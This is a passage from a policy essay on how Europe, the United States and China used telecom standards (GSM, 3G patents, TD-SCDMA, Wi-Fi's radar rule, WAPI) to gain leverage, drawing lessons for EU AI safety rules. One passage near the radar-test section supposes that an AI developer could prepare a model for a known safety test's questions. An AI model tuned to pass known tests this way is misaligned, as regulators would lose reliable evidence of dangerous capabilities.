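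Some foreign adopters wanted changes to GSM, and Europe gave up some control over the standard to keep it unified. American operators needed a standard from an American body, so a committee there produced a version for the 1900 MHz band. Small differences developed between the two versions, and in 1997 the two sides agreed to merge their specifications. China's government chose GSM as a national standard in 1994. Chinese operators then found that part of the system could not handle networks as large as theirs, and asked their manufacturers to write a Chinese variant. The European standards body ETSI, which had taken over GSM in 1989, prevented this by letting the Chinese companies bring their requirements to its own committees, at first only as observers.

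### Was Europe behind?

Europe's national markets were too small for manufacturers to achieve economies of scale, so services were expensive and technology lagged behind America's, according to teaching material from TU Delft. Several countries had also imported their analogue technology from the United States.

Europe's leading manufacturers and some of its operators were much stronger than this suggests. The Nordic network had opened in 1981 with international roaming, and Arnold and colleagues credit Sweden's state operator with creating one of the world's most advanced mobile markets. The same operator had worked with Ericsson to develop a telephone exchange that became a basis for Ericsson's GSM equipment. Ericsson's own engineers say their GSM proposal did well because they had experience running a mobile system, while the Franco-German proposals were more theoretical. Nokia had also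 built equipment for the Nordic analogue network before moving to GSM.

Arnold and colleagues wrote their study for the Swedish agency whose predecessors had funded the research, so they had a reason to emphasise its importance. They found that public funding was probably necessary for Ericsson's success but far from sufficient. Even if they overstate the role of funding, their account of Ericsson's skills before GSM makes it hard to call Europe a lagging bloc in mobile technology.

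The United States was also slower to make spectrum available for digital phones. By the end of 1993, Europe had more than a million GSM users. The American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, did not finish its first auction of spectrum for the new digital services until March 1995, when every European country already had at least one GSM operator. GSM shows how a region with capable companies can gain by uniting its divided market, but it is much weaker evidence that a region without such companies can direct those of other countries.

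### Who gained, and how patents kept others out

Bach (2000) argues in *International Cooperation and the Logic of Networks* that a common market gave European manufacturers enough scale to become world leaders. Ericsson grew from a maker of fixed-line equipment into a mobile company with more than 100,000 employees at its peak, and Nokia went on to sell roughly 40% of the world's mobile phones. Arnold and colleagues think Ericsson's early lead was crucial and that coming second would largely have prevented its growth in mobile telephony.

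Patents help to explain why the gains went to a small group. An essential patent is one that anyone who implements a standard must license. If the GSM specification requires a particular way of compressing speech and a company has patented it, no manufacturer can make a GSM phone without that company's permission. The standard's designers tried to prevent any one patent holder from blocking it, but *Intellectual property rights and standardization* (Bekkers, Verspagen and Smits, 2002) found that the finished specification contained many essential patents. Companies claimed about 140 for GSM and more than 1,200 for the next generation.

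Motorola, an American company, was one of the biggest patent holders. It had little interest in selling licences for cash and preferred cross-licensing, in which two companies let each other use their patents. Ericsson and Nokia could do this because Motorola needed their patents too. A newcomer with no essential patents had nothing to trade, so it might have to pay every holder separately. If five holders each asked for 3% of the price of a phone, the newcomer would start with a cost disadvantage of 15%. A holder could also refuse to license its patents to the newcomer at all.

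In *Intellectual property rights, strategic technology agreements and market structure*, Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen (2002) report that five manufacturers, Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens, Motorola and Alcatel, came to supply about 85% or more of the GSM market. They found that Motorola's patents were strong enough to let it dictate who else could enter. The operators had tried to use the memorandum to give companies more equal patent terms, but Temple admits they did not entirely succeed. The swaps did spread the technology among the main suppliers, but Bekkers and West (2006), in *The effect of strategic patenting on cumulative innovation in UMTS standardization*, describe the patents as a high barrier for later entrants.

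Europe had influence over Motorola, which built to a European specification so that it could sell to European operators. But Motorola also earned money from doing so and gained power over its competitors, some of them European. Controlling the standard's text did not let European governments decide who profited from it.

### The American alternative

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission let operators choose among four digital technologies, including GSM and CDMA. Gandal and colleagues compared this policy with Europe's and doubted that Europe's was clearly better.

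The network-effect argument for a single standard has a weakness, because two phones can reach each other without using the same technology. American networks were interconnected, so a customer on a CDMA network could call a GSM customer as easily as another CDMA customer. Without a common standard, people lose the ability to use their phone on somebody else's network. This matters a great deal if each network covers only part of the country, and much less once several cover all of it. By 2003, three of the American technologies had nearly equivalent nationwide coverage.

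Europe's policy still had advantages. A customer could travel across the continent with one phone many years before American networks achieved similar coverage. Larger production runs also made equipment cheaper and gave customers more handsets to choose from.

Adopting a single standard reduced variety in the technology. European operators could not try CDMA in the GSM bands, although CDMA networks elsewhere offered more and better data services. Competition between technologies also led to improvements in each, and at least early on they competed on price. CDMA succeeded in America despite GSM's head start, and both main third-generation standards, including the one Europe favoured, used coding methods derived from it. If Europe had waited, it might have chosen a different standard, but it would have gone without digital phones for longer.

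Gandal and colleagues do not conclude whether one standard or several worked better, partly because Europe and the United States differed in other ways. American regulators released digital spectrum later, and rules such as who pays for a call to a mobile phone also affect how many people buy one. A simple comparison of subscriber numbers cannot separate these influences from the effect of having one standard or several.

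A mandate is also risky if officials choose too early, as Gandal and colleagues think Europe and Japan did with high-definition television. An AI safety law runs the same risk if it prescribes one way of testing or training models before researchers know which works best. The law can avoid much of this risk by stating the result a developer must achieve and leaving the method open, though that again raises the problem of abstract requirements that Almada and Radu describe.

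### What an AI safety rule shares with GSM

The EU can write safety rules, as it has done with the AI Act and the Code of Practice. But the GSM standard was far more exact, and a laboratory could test whether a phone complied by connecting it to a simulator.

For AI, the closest match to reserved spectrum is control over access to the European market, since both give public authorities control over something a company needs to sell there. But governments set aside the GSM frequencies before anyone had built a network, and operators received a valuable resource in return for using the common standard. The AI Act applies to models that Europeans already use and depend on, and developers that comply gain only the right to keep selling them.

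An AI safety rule has no committed buyers like those who signed the memorandum. Governments and large companies could take on that role by promising to buy, from a fixed date, only models that had passed specified safety tests. Developers would then have a commercial reason to prepare for the tests, but the buyers would have to accept worse or more expensive models if the best ones failed.

The largest difference between GSM and AI is that Europe had its own manufacturers of GSM equipment. If Motorola had refused to make it, European operators could have bought it from Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens or Alcatel, provided Motorola still licensed its patents. If American AI developers refuse to meet a European safety rule, European customers have few comparable suppliers at home.

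## Third-generation mobile: patents, trade threats and China's own standard

European engineers tried to repeat GSM's success with the third generation of mobile phones (3G), which would carry internet data as well as calls. They chose a form of CDMA, an American technology that Europe's second-generation networks had not used. Qualcomm, the Californian company that had pioneered CDMA phones, said nobody could build the new system without using its patents. China, which was further behind than Europe, wrote its own 3G standard.

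### Two refusals

On 29 January 1998 ETSI chose wideband CDMA (W-CDMA), which Ericsson and Nokia backed, as the main radio technology for its 3G system, UMTS. Hjelm, in *Standards and Intellectual Property Rights in the Age of Global Communication*, traces the dispute that followed. W-CDMA suited GSM operators because it was compatible with their networks. Operators in America and Asia that used IS-95, Qualcomm's second-generation system, preferred cdma2000, a rival 3G design that let them upgrade their networks instead of starting again. The two designs differed mainly in the channel from mast to phone, in how the network kept time, and in chip rate, the speed at which a transmitter applies its code to the signal.

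In late April 1998 Qualcomm told ETSI that it would withhold its patents unless W-CDMA became compatible with IS-95. ETSI asked for an unconditional answer, and in August Qualcomm (1998) refused to license on ETSI's terms. It would license its patents only for a single worldwide CDMA standard that worked equally well with GSM's core network (the switching system behind the masts) and the American one. Where engineers disagreed over a detail, Qualcomm wanted the standard to use the option that performed better or, if neither was clearly better, the one closest to existing technology. This last rule would probably have favoured Qualcomm, because the CDMA phones already in use followed its system.

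Ericsson then refused to license its own patents for cdma2000, according to *A new fight*, a chapter of Ericsson's company history. One of these patents covered soft handoff, which keeps a moving phone connected to two masts at once so that the call does not drop. Ericsson also denied that W-CDMA used any of Qualcomm's patents. The two companies had been suing each other over CDMA since the mid-1990s.

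The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, was meanwhile choosing the standards it would recommend worldwide. Under its patent policy, a patent holder could waive its rights, promise to license on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or refuse. If the holder refused, the ITU could not issue a recommendation based on that technology. The ITU (1999) admitted that it had no way to check whether a company's patents covered a rival's design, so a company could block a competitor even if its claim was wrong.

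In October 1998 Qualcomm told the ITU that it would license its patents for cdma2000 but not for the European and Japanese versions of W-CDMA, or for related Korean and American proposals. Ericsson blocked cdma2000 and another Korean design. On 7 December the ITU (1998) warned that it might have to drop every CDMA proposal. That would leave only designs based on time-sharing, the method GSM used, so each company was risking its own standard by blocking the other's.

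Neither company had given way by the deadline at the end of the year, but the ITU did not carry out its threat. The ITU (1999) announced that fourteen large operators, including NTT DoCoMo of Japan, China Telecom and Sprint PCS, had written to support its work and call for fair licensing. Most of the experts who met in Kuala Lumpur on 6 February 1999 wanted the engineering to continue while the companies negotiated. If the dispute lasted until the final vote in November, the ITU would remove whatever the two companies were still blocking.

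### The trade threat

The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 128/1999/EC* (1999), dated 14 December 1998, required member states to have a licensing system for UMTS by the start of 2000 and to allow services by 1 January 2002. They also had to ensure that operators followed ETSI's standards for UMTS where these existed. This went further than the GSM directive, although the Decision did not name W-CDMA.

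Five days later four senior American officials, including Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Trade Representative Charlene Barshefsky, wrote to Martin Bangemann, the European commissioner for telecommunications. They objected to "a single mandatory standard for wireless equipment and services" (European Voice, 1999) and suggested that such a standard might break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. America was then the weaker side in this industry. *U.S. Urges Europe Not To Impose A Digital-Wireless Standard* (1998), a news report from the same week, forecast that West European manufacturers would sell 17.8 million digital phones that year and American manufacturers 6.2 million.

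Bangemann replied on 15 January 1999. By Ericsson's account, his main point was that only one operator in each country had to use the European technology, so that travellers' phones would work everywhere, and the others could use what they liked. He was also surprised that Washington "seems to be asking for regulatory intervention in an industry-led process", according to CORDIS's *Bangemann clarifies EU policy on 3G mobile communications*. This was a fair reply, because American politicians were objecting to a European mandate while pressing for their own. The previous September, the Senate had called for a single world standard compatible with every existing system, which was close to what Qualcomm wanted.

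The Americans had a case too, because the Decision's article on standards contains no such one-operator rule and a right to build a cdma2000 network in Europe was worth little in practice. Some in the American industry doubted that anyone would finance a network whose customers could not use their phones across the continent (Gregson, 1999, *EC MAINTAINS SUPPORT OF PAN-EUROPEAN W-CDMA NETWORK*). The Clinton administration threatened more than once to complain to the WTO. The following year the Commission planned to ask ETSI to write standards for all the technologies the ITU had approved, including cdma2000 (Gregson, *U.S. cautious about EC plans for multiple standards*). A Qualcomm manager attributed this plan to Europe's WTO obligations.

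American pressure therefore seems to have softened the Commission's stated position, but nearly all European operators still chose W-CDMA.

Retaliation would also have hurt some Americans. Three senators, including Charles Robb of Virginia, urged Barshefsky to act against European barriers. RCR Wireless' *ROBB READY TO USE TRADE AUTHORITY FOR 3G* reported that Ericsson's largest plant for phones and base stations was in Virginia and employed 3,200 people.

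### The settlement of March 1999

At a meeting of European and American executives on 17 February 1999, Roland Mahler of Deutsche Telekom's mobile operator proposed a compromise, a single CDMA standard with three modes. One mode resembled W-CDMA, another resembled cdma2000, and the third was for unpaired frequencies. Each operator would choose which mode to use. The executives agreed to pursue the idea, but Gregson's *U.S., EUROPEAN EXECS AGREE ON HARMONIZED 3G CDMA FRAME WORK* noted at the time that it left the arguments over patents and chip rates unresolved.

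After secret negotiations, Ericsson and Qualcomm settled on 25 March. According to Qualcomm's announcement, they dropped their lawsuits, licensed their CDMA patents to each other, and promised to license everyone else on fair terms for any of the three modes. Both would pay royalties on the CDMA phones they sold. Ericsson also bought Qualcomm's network equipment business. The ITU approved the detailed specifications on 5 November.

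Qualcomm had demanded a single standard and got one mostly in name. It did get support for both types of core network in every mode. Later in 1999 the industry also lowered W-CDMA's chip rate from 4.096 to 3.84 million chips per second, closer to cdma2000's, so the dispute changed the engineering slightly. Ericsson and Nokia kept the design they had chosen, and Qualcomm could now collect royalties on a European standard it had not helped to write.

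It is hard to tell how much the American government contributed to the settlement. Ericsson's director of EU affairs told European Voice (1999) that the industry had solved the problem without interference, but he had an interest in saying so. An ITU deadline alone could explain the timing. The ITU was due to fix the main features of 3G by 31 March, six days after the settlement, and both companies stood to lose their standards if the deadlock continued.

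### Who owned the standard

The patent problem was much larger than these two companies. Bekkers and West compared GSM and UMTS six years after each had its first stable specification:

| | GSM | UMTS |
|---|---|---|
| Companies claiming essential patents | 23 | 73 |
| Essential patents claimed | 140 | 1,227 |
| Estimated total royalty | 0–13% | 20% |

The rise in the number of companies is somewhat overstated, because the 73 include some that claimed patents only on GSM. ETSI's register listed 52 companies for UMTS. The royalty figures are estimates of what a manufacturer would owe if it had to pay every patent holder. A 20% royalty would be €40 on a €200 phone. Cross-licensing had spared the leading GSM manufacturers most or all such royalties.

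Swapping patents worked less well for UMTS. Nokia claimed 248 patents, Ericsson 244, Qualcomm 228 and InterDigital, another American company, 168. These four held 72% of the total. InterDigital's telecommunications revenue was below €135 million a year, and several patent holders made no products at all. A company that doesn't make phones has no use for other companies' phone patents, so it has no reason to accept them instead of cash.

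In 2002 Nokia tried to limit total royalties to 5%, but the few companies that backed it would commit only to "reasonable" licences. A patent pool, which would have let manufacturers license many patents in one deal, attracted only seven of the 73 companies and one of the ten largest holders.

Declared patents are a poor measure of who invented the technology. Companies decide for themselves which of their patents to declare essential, and Bekkers and West cite a 2005 estimate by Goodman and Myers that only 21% of declared 3G patents were essential. Many firms also set the terms of a patent swap by counting patents, which rewards those that declare more. The count can also be too low, because six companies said they owned essential patents without listing any.

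Qualcomm had applied for 199 of its patents by the end of 1996, before ETSI made its choice. Applications by Nokia and Ericsson peaked in 1998 and 1999, while their engineers were helping to write the specification. Later patents also cited Qualcomm's more often, an average of 1.5 times each, compared with 0.75 for Ericsson's and 0.33 for Nokia's. This fits the view that Qualcomm owned more of the underlying technology, while the European companies gained many of their patents by taking part in the drafting.

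What the count does measure reasonably well is bargaining power, because a manufacturer facing 200 claims can't afford to challenge each one in court.

### Did the standard cause Europe's expensive, late start?

European governments sold 3G frequencies when expectations for the mobile internet were highest. According to Klemperer (2002), operators in Germany and the United Kingdom paid $80 billion in all, which was more than €600 per inhabitant and over 2% of the two countries' GDP. The Decision of 1998 had warned against "excessive fees" but did not limit them.

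The common standard can't explain why 3G licence prices varied so much within the EU, because every member country had the same one. Operators paid €240 per head in Italy, €170 in the Netherlands and €100 in Austria. Switzerland, outside the EU, raised €20. Klemperer (2001) judged that the licences were worth similar amounts and attributed the differences to the order of the auctions and to poor designs, which in some countries put off new bidders and made collusion easier. The standard may have raised bids everywhere by promising a continent-wide market, but we can't tell that from a comparison within Europe.

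The delays are harder to explain. The European Commission's *The introduction of Third Generation Mobile Communications in the European Union* (2001) reported that 11 of the 15 member states had issued licences by March 2001. According to EUR-Lex's *Third-generation mobile communications*, nearly all had done so by June 2002, five months after the date set for services, but operators were building networks more slowly than expected. The first W-CDMA networks for the general public in Britain and Italy opened in March 2003.

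W-CDMA could be launched earlier, as NTT DoCoMo showed by opening a network in Japan in October 2001. But South Korea's SK Telecom had started an early version of cdma2000 a year before that, by upgrading its existing CDMA network. Choosing a technology that required new radio equipment therefore probably caused some delay. Europe's GSM operators would have needed new radio equipment for Qualcomm's cdma2000 too, however, so choosing it would not have let them launch as SK Telecom did, by upgrading. Bekkers and West also think that the accumulated royalties contributed to slow adoption.

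### China's TD-SCDMA

The ITU's 1998 list of candidates included TD-SCDMA, a proposal from the China Academy of Telecommunication Technology, the state research institute behind the equipment maker Datang. The German company Siemens helped develop the technology. In TD-SCDMA, the phone and the mast take turns on the same frequency, whereas the main form of W-CDMA uses a separate band for each direction. The ITU's *Harmonization activities related to IMT-2000 Radio Transmission Technologies* (1998) also describes "smart" antennas, which the design made simple to add and would increase the network's capacity.

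The ITU accepted TD-SCDMA as one of its 3G technologies in 2000. China issued its first 3G licences in January 2009, more than seven years after Japan launched 3G. Many observers attributed the delay to the government's wish to give its own standard time to mature, although the government was also reorganising the state-owned operators in 2008.

The government gave TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, by far the largest operator. China Unicom got W-CDMA and China Telecom got cdma2000. This was roughly the arrangement Bangemann had described for Europe, with one network on the home standard and room for others. American officials had been watching for something stricter. The US Trade Representative's *2004 Section 1377 Review* (2004) objected to mandatory single-technology standards that China was considering, including a security rule for Wi-Fi.

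China Mobile had to create a market for TD-SCDMA equipment, which hardly anyone else wanted and no major foreign operator adopted. Its 3G customers grew from about 21 million at the end of 2010 to about 190 million at the end of 2013, but that was only a quarter of its customers. By then, China Unicom had moved more than two-fifths of its customers to 3G, and China Telecom more than half.

TD-SCDMA failed as an attempt to set a world standard, and it left Chinese customers with slower service for years. Its defenders argue that China gained bargaining power and skills.

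Bekkers and West wrote in 2006 that China had used the prospect of TD-SCDMA to encourage lower royalties on the two foreign standards. The logic is sound, because a buyer with an alternative can refuse a high price, but they give no figures. The clearest cut in Qualcomm's royalties on phones sold in China came in 2015 through an antitrust case, in which the company was also fined $975 million. China's power in that case came from its market and its competition law, so it did not need a standard of its own.

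TD-SCDMA did give China Mobile some influence over foreign manufacturers. In January 2014, Apple began selling a version of the iPhone through China Mobile that could use TD-SCDMA as well as the carrier's new 4G network. Apple was willing to build to a Chinese standard to reach 760 million customers, but it made a separate model for that market and left its other phones unchanged. The cost model predicts this kind of differentiation when a separate version is cheap.

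The argument about skills is stronger. TD-LTE, a form of 4G in which uploads and downloads also share a frequency, became part of the worldwide standard, and operators in Japan, India and the United States used it. Most 5G networks work the same way in their main frequency bands, and Huawei and ZTE became leading suppliers. Experience with TD-SCDMA must have helped Chinese engineers with some of this.

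TD-SCDMA was not the only way for Chinese companies to learn, though. Bekkers and West list Huawei among the companies that had declared UMTS patents to ETSI by September 2005, more than three years before China licensed TD-SCDMA. Sharing a frequency was not unique to China either, since ETSI had chosen a similar method for unpaired bands in January 1998. Chinese companies might have reached the same position in 5G by selling W-CDMA equipment abroad, but there is no way to test this. TD-SCDMA surely needed a state that could order the country's largest operator to buy it, and the EU has no such power over the buyers of AI models.

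### Two limits on a bloc's leverage

Qualcomm's refusal shows that a bloc can choose a standard and still need a leading foreign company's permission to use it. AI safety rules are less exposed to this problem, because a developer does not need a rival's patents to test its model for dangerous capabilities. A single company also cannot veto the rules by refusing them. Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice left the Code in place for everyone else, whereas one company's letter could stop an ITU recommendation.

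But regulators still depend on the developer for access to the model they need to examine, and usually for some help from the people who built it. The developer can also keep the model out of Europe, since it has made no fair-licensing promise that would oblige it to sell there. In 1999 the ITU's rules gave Qualcomm a reason to settle because its own standard was also at risk, whereas a frontier developer that stays out of Europe risks only its European revenue.

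The other limit is retaliation by the leading country's government. The US government intervened within five days over a market that barely existed yet, on behalf of companies that were losing to European ones. Europe could resist because it had two of the world's strongest manufacturers, and because some Americans worked for them. Europe has no AI developer as strong, so the United States would risk less by retaliating over AI rules.

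European AI rules may be easier to defend in a trade dispute than the EU's 3G policy was. Critics could accuse the EU of choosing a 3G technology to suit Ericsson and Nokia, whereas the AI Act imposes the same duties on French and Californian developers. But most of the companies with the heaviest duties are American, and American officials have called the EU's digital rules discriminatory for that reason.

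## Wi-Fi: a failed European standard, a radar rule and a Chinese security mandate

Wireless computer networks gave Europe and China another chance to influence a technology that American companies led. Wi-Fi is the trade name for equipment that follows the IEEE's 802.11 family of standards. ETSI's rival standard, HiperLAN, failed. European radio regulators also required equipment in the 5 gigahertz (GHz) band to avoid interfering with radar, which changed the design of Wi-Fi. China tried to make its own security method for wireless networks compulsory, backed down under American pressure, and later imposed a milder version on mobile phones.

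The radar rule is the closest of the three to an AI safety rule, because avoiding radar benefits armed forces and weather services without making a router more useful to its owner.

### HiperLAN against 802.11

Work on HiperLAN began in 1991. Jacquet, who helped design it at a French public research institute, describes the work in *The battle between Wi-Fi (IEEE) and HiperLAN (ETSI)*. ETSI's engineers aimed for 23 million bits per second (Mbit/s), while the American design offered 1 Mbit/s with a proven radio technique. To reach the higher speed, ETSI's group chose a way of cleaning up the signal that had worked for GSM but now had to run 100 to 1,000 times faster, which was probably too demanding for consumer electronics in the 1990s. When the team showed a prototype to the European Commission in 1995, a discreet wire still joined the transmitter to the receiver because the two could not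 yet synchronise by radio.

HiperLAN was better at sharing a channel. Computers on a wireless network send data in bursts, so two of them may transmit at once and spoil both messages. The first American design borrowed its solution from Ethernet, the standard for cabled networks, in which a computer detects a collision and tries again after a random wait. A radio can't detect a collision, because its own signal is more than a billion times stronger than one from three metres away. HiperLAN devices therefore alternated very short periods of sending and listening before each message, to check whether another device was trying to use the channel. In simulations in spring 1994 the American method performed far worse, and the IEEE's engineers hurriedly revised it to work more like HiperLAN's. Jacquet concludes that HiperLAN survived inside Wi-Fi, though he helped design HiperLAN and so has an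 interest in that conclusion.

ETSI published the standard in 1995, but no product ever used it. The IEEE finished the first version of 802.11 in November 1997, and 802.11 equipment was well established around the world by 1999, according to Hettich and Schröther's *IEEE 802.11 or ETSI BRAN HIPERLAN/2* (1999).

ETSI tried again with HiperLAN/2, which came out in 2000. This time it had worked with the IEEE on the radio signal, so HiperLAN/2 used almost the same signal as 802.11a, the IEEE's new standard for 5 GHz, and both could reach 54 Mbit/s. They differed in who decided when a device could transmit. An 802.11a device listened for a gap and then waited a random time. In HiperLAN/2, a central station divided every two milliseconds into slots and assigned them to devices.

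Hettich and Schröther calculated how much data 802.11a and HiperLAN/2 would deliver. At the lowest speed, 6 Mbit/s, 802.11a did slightly better, with 5.5 Mbit/s against 5.0. At the highest speed, it delivered 34.8 Mbit/s, while HiperLAN/2 delivered 44.8. The waiting times in 802.11a were the same at every speed, so they wasted a larger share of a fast channel. In a simulation that mixed voice calls with ordinary data, HiperLAN/2 carried about twice as much data.

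Central control also made HiperLAN/2 more complex, so each device needed a more powerful processor. Hettich and Schröther guessed that 802.11 would win the cheap end of the market and HiperLAN/2 the demanding customers, but 802.11 won both. Geier's *HiperLAN/2* (March 2003) still described the European standard as very efficient and fully in line with Europe's spectrum rules. The German reference site ITWissen lists it as discontinued since 2008.

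HiperLAN received much of the official support that GSM had received. European governments paid for some of the research. CEPT, which had started the GSM project, reserved frequencies at 5 GHz for HiperLAN in 1996 and added more in 1999. American rules allowed HiperLAN/2 in the 5 GHz band, while European rules kept 802.11a out of it.

The European standard lacked committed buyers. Nobody needed a licence to run a small wireless network, so there were no large operators to sign a promise like the GSM memorandum, and Jacquet recalls that companies with "deep pockets" took little interest. Customers also had an alternative to the reserved band, because they could buy slower Wi-Fi equipment for the 2.4 GHz band, which was open to everyone. Once they had it, they needed a reason to start again with a better standard.

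### The radar rule

Many European countries ran military radar in the frequencies that HiperLAN needed. CEPT's *ERC Decision of 29 November 1999 on the harmonised frequency bands* (1999) made radar avoidance a condition of using those frequencies. It allowed HiperLAN equipment to use 455 megahertz (MHz) of spectrum in two blocks. In the lower block, from 5150 to 5350 MHz, equipment had to stay indoors and transmit at no more than 200 milliwatts. In the upper block, from 5470 to 5725 MHz, it could work outdoors at up to 1 watt.

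Equipment also needed dynamic frequency selection and transmitter power control. Dynamic frequency selection makes a network check a channel for other users, especially radar, and move if it finds any. *ETSI DFS regulatory*, a page for Wi-Fi programmers, lists the timings in a later version of the European test standard. A device must listen for 60 seconds before it uses a channel. If radar appears, the device has 10 seconds to leave and must then stay away for 30 minutes. Transmitter power control had to cut average power by at least 3 decibels, or about half.

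The regulators did not invent these features. HiperLAN's designers had offered frequency selection as a safeguard in January 1999, when they asked for permission to use stronger antennas (IEEE, 1999). By the end of 2000, a published HiperLAN/2 specification included both features. The requirement therefore added little work for HiperLAN/2, while 802.11a needed new engineering. The decision also reserved the band for equipment that followed European standards, so at first Wi-Fi devices could not use it, even if they avoided radar perfectly.

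An American manufacturer could reasonably have called this protectionism, but the danger to radar was real. The radar requirement and the reservation for HiperLAN later had very different outcomes.

### Did the rule cause 802.11h?

The IEEE responded to the European decision with 802.11h, an amendment that added frequency selection and power control to Wi-Fi. Haasz (2000) announced in *PAR Approvals* that the IEEE had approved the project on 7 December 2000, a year after CEPT's decision. The proposed amendment's title ended with the words "in Europe", and the attached application form cites CEPT's decision by number and gives the project's purpose as "enabling regulatory acceptance of 802.11 5GHz products".

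A year later, an engineer at the American equipment maker Cisco proposed cutting the draft to the project's approved scope, because the project's main goal was "to enable the operation of 802.11a in Europe" as fast as possible (Myles 2001, *Suggested revision of TGh draft D1.0*). The shorter draft lists CEPT's decision among its references and has a field that specifies how far each device should reduce its power. The field's normal setting is 3 decibels, the same as the European figure.

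The industry's own history is consistent with this. Kruys, Vangeel and colleagues (2007), who worked for companies such as Cisco, Intel and Motorola, wrote *Spectrum Sharing in the 5 GHz Band* for the Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry's trade association. They recall that manufacturers with worldwide sales feared that Europe would keep the band for HiperLAN. The manufacturers started the 802.11h project on the assumption that 802.11a could be sold everywhere if it met the European requirements.

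Engineers would probably have added some of these features without the European rule, since choosing a clear channel helps a crowded office network and lower power saves battery life. But no customer would have paid for a router that fell silent for a minute to listen for radar, and American rules did not require it at the time. Hatch (2002), in *Draft United States Preliminary Views on WRC-03*, a letter from the agency that manages the US government's own spectrum, described the existing American safeguards as limits on power and antennas, along with a duty to fix any interference. The European rule therefore very probably caused 802.11h, or at least its radar avoidance.

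This was leverage, and the amendment changed how equipment behaved, not just its paperwork. But Myles's draft let the new features be switched on or off, and its definitions described them as meeting the rules of "some regulatory domains". A manufacturer could build one design for the world and turn on radar avoidance only where the law required it. Europe had changed the standard, but the spread of radar avoidance to other countries still depended on their governments.

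In return, Europe gave up the privilege for HiperLAN. When ETSI saw how well 802.11 was doing, it rewrote its test standard so that any technology could pass, and sent the new version for national votes in June 2003. In Germany, private users could run 5 GHz Wi-Fi outdoors after 802.11h arrived that September, according to LANCOM Systems' *IEEE 802.11h*, a manufacturer's manual. In 2004 CEPT replaced its decision with one that covered every kind of wireless local network, and the European Commission told all member states to open the band by 31 October 2005. The radar duty remained. It and the HiperLAN privilege had been in the same decision, from the same regulators and for the same market, so the difference in outcome must come from what each one required.

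### How the rule reached American law

CEPT had wanted worldwide rules from the start, partly so that European manufacturers could sell in America and Japan. Its chance came in June 2003 at the world radio conference in Geneva, where governments revise the treaty on the use of radio frequencies. Three days before the conference opened, the ITU approved a technical recommendation on detecting radar. In *Resolution 229* (2003), the conference concluded that wireless networks and radar could share these frequencies "only" with techniques such as dynamic frequency selection, and it made the measures in that recommendation compulsory. The resolution used the same two blocks of spectrum and the same 3-decibel power cut that CEPT had chosen in 1999, but gave governments more freedom to allow outdoor use in part of the lower block.

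America's Federal Communications Commission (FCC) followed in November. Its *Revision of Parts 2 and 15 of the Commission's Rules* (2003) opened the upper block to Wi-Fi and required radar detection there. It also extended the requirement to 5250–5350 MHz, where American devices had operated without radar detection for almost six years and nobody had reported interference to the FCC. Manufacturers had one year to stop seeking approval for old designs in that band and two years to stop selling them.

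There is good evidence that Europe influenced this decision. The Wi-Fi Alliance had petitioned the FCC in January 2002 to open the upper block because this would match the European allocation and allow the same products to be sold in both markets. The FCC gave the same reason when it agreed, saying that manufacturers could save money by selling one product in most of the world. The provisional American test for radar detection was also based on ETSI's.

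But the American armed forces wanted protection for their own radar. *5 GHz accord reached* (Gregson, 2003) reported that officials, the Department of Defense and the industry agreed on a common position only after months of hard negotiation. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which represents federal users of spectrum, backed opening the band as long as devices actively avoided interference (NTIA, 2003). The NTIA would surely have demanded some protection even if Europe had never regulated.

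The most likely explanation combines the two. Europe supplied a method and a draft test that manufacturers already had to prepare for, and the Pentagon had the power to insist that America use them. The United States might have kept the upper block closed or relied on stricter power limits without the European rule, and the FCC might have opened the block with weaker conditions if the Pentagon had not been involved. The European decision was a cause of the American rule, but we can't say it was enough on its own.

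The FCC also adapted the rule, letting devices use up to 1 watt outdoors in a band where Europe allowed only 200 milliwatts indoors, and requiring power control only for equipment above 500 milliwatts. Some companies objected to radar detection altogether. Arcwave said detection would make products unusable if they relied on the cable industry's data protocol, and Works D'Arndt feared it would make connections unreliable. The FCC replied that Arcwave could keep selling its existing products during the transition and that the cable protocol could change.

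### Passing the test without avoiding radar

Writing the rule was easier than writing a test for it. In America, officials, the military and manufacturers took about three more years to agree on how to test devices, according to RCR Wireless' *5 GHz Wi-Fi pact reached for testing, guidelines*. The upper block formally opened only in June 2006, when the FCC published the final test.

Europe moved faster, but the first version of ETSI's test standard, published in August 2003, used only three sample radar signals. National authorities then found equipment on sale that could detect those three and no others. Kruys and his co-authors say this equipment met the standard but broke the regulation, which required devices to protect actual radar. ETSI added a much wider range of signals in 2005.

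By the end of 2006, regulators were also reporting interference with weather radar. The radar detection worked, but users or network operators had switched it off. ETSI changed the standard again so that users could not access the setting.

An AI developer could similarly prepare a model for the questions in a known safety test, or a customer could remove a safeguard after release. Radar operators could see interference on their screens, which gave radio regulators independent evidence of failure and let them revise the test without arguing about whether the problem existed. An AI regulator might learn that a test for dangerous capabilities had missed something only after somebody used the model to cause harm.

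The radar rule avoided locking in the wrong technology because the ITU set the signal strength a device had to detect and how it should respond, but left manufacturers to decide how to recognise radar. Governments still apply the rule. They revised Resolution 229 at the 2023 conference, and the Wi-Fi Alliance's *What is dynamic frequency selection (DFS)?* lists the United States among the countries that require radar detection in parts of the band.

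### China's WAPI mandate

In May 2003 China issued two standards for wireless networks that included its own security method, WAPI, and were due to become compulsory on 1 December. Wi-Fi needed better security because a patient eavesdropper could recover the secret key used by its original system, and the IEEE had not yet finished the replacement, 802.11i.

China disclosed the encryption algorithm only to eleven Chinese firms, including Huawei, ZTE and Legend (now Lenovo). Eastwood (2004), in *Moderator's Remarks*, told an American standards conference that a foreign manufacturer would have to work with one of these firms to sell wireless equipment in China. Eastwood also quoted a Chinese official, Zhang Qi, who warned that without patents of their own, Chinese manufacturers were "vulnerable to patent disputes". That worry was reasonable given China's experience with royalties on foreign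 technology, but it had little to do with network security.

Foreign companies first argued with Chinese officials on technical grounds, and in November the government postponed the deadline to June 2004. In December it published the list of compulsory partners. *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004) recounts what followed from the perspective of the American technology industry's lobby, where Rollins worked. The industry asked Washington for help early in 2004. In March the State Department, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative sent two Chinese vice premiers a joint letter, complaining that the rule would cut Chinese products off from the world market and that forcing companies to hand technology to local partners appeared to break China's commitments to the World Trade Organization. Vice President Dick Cheney raised the matter in April, and on 21 April Vice Premier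 Wu Yi announced an indefinite delay.

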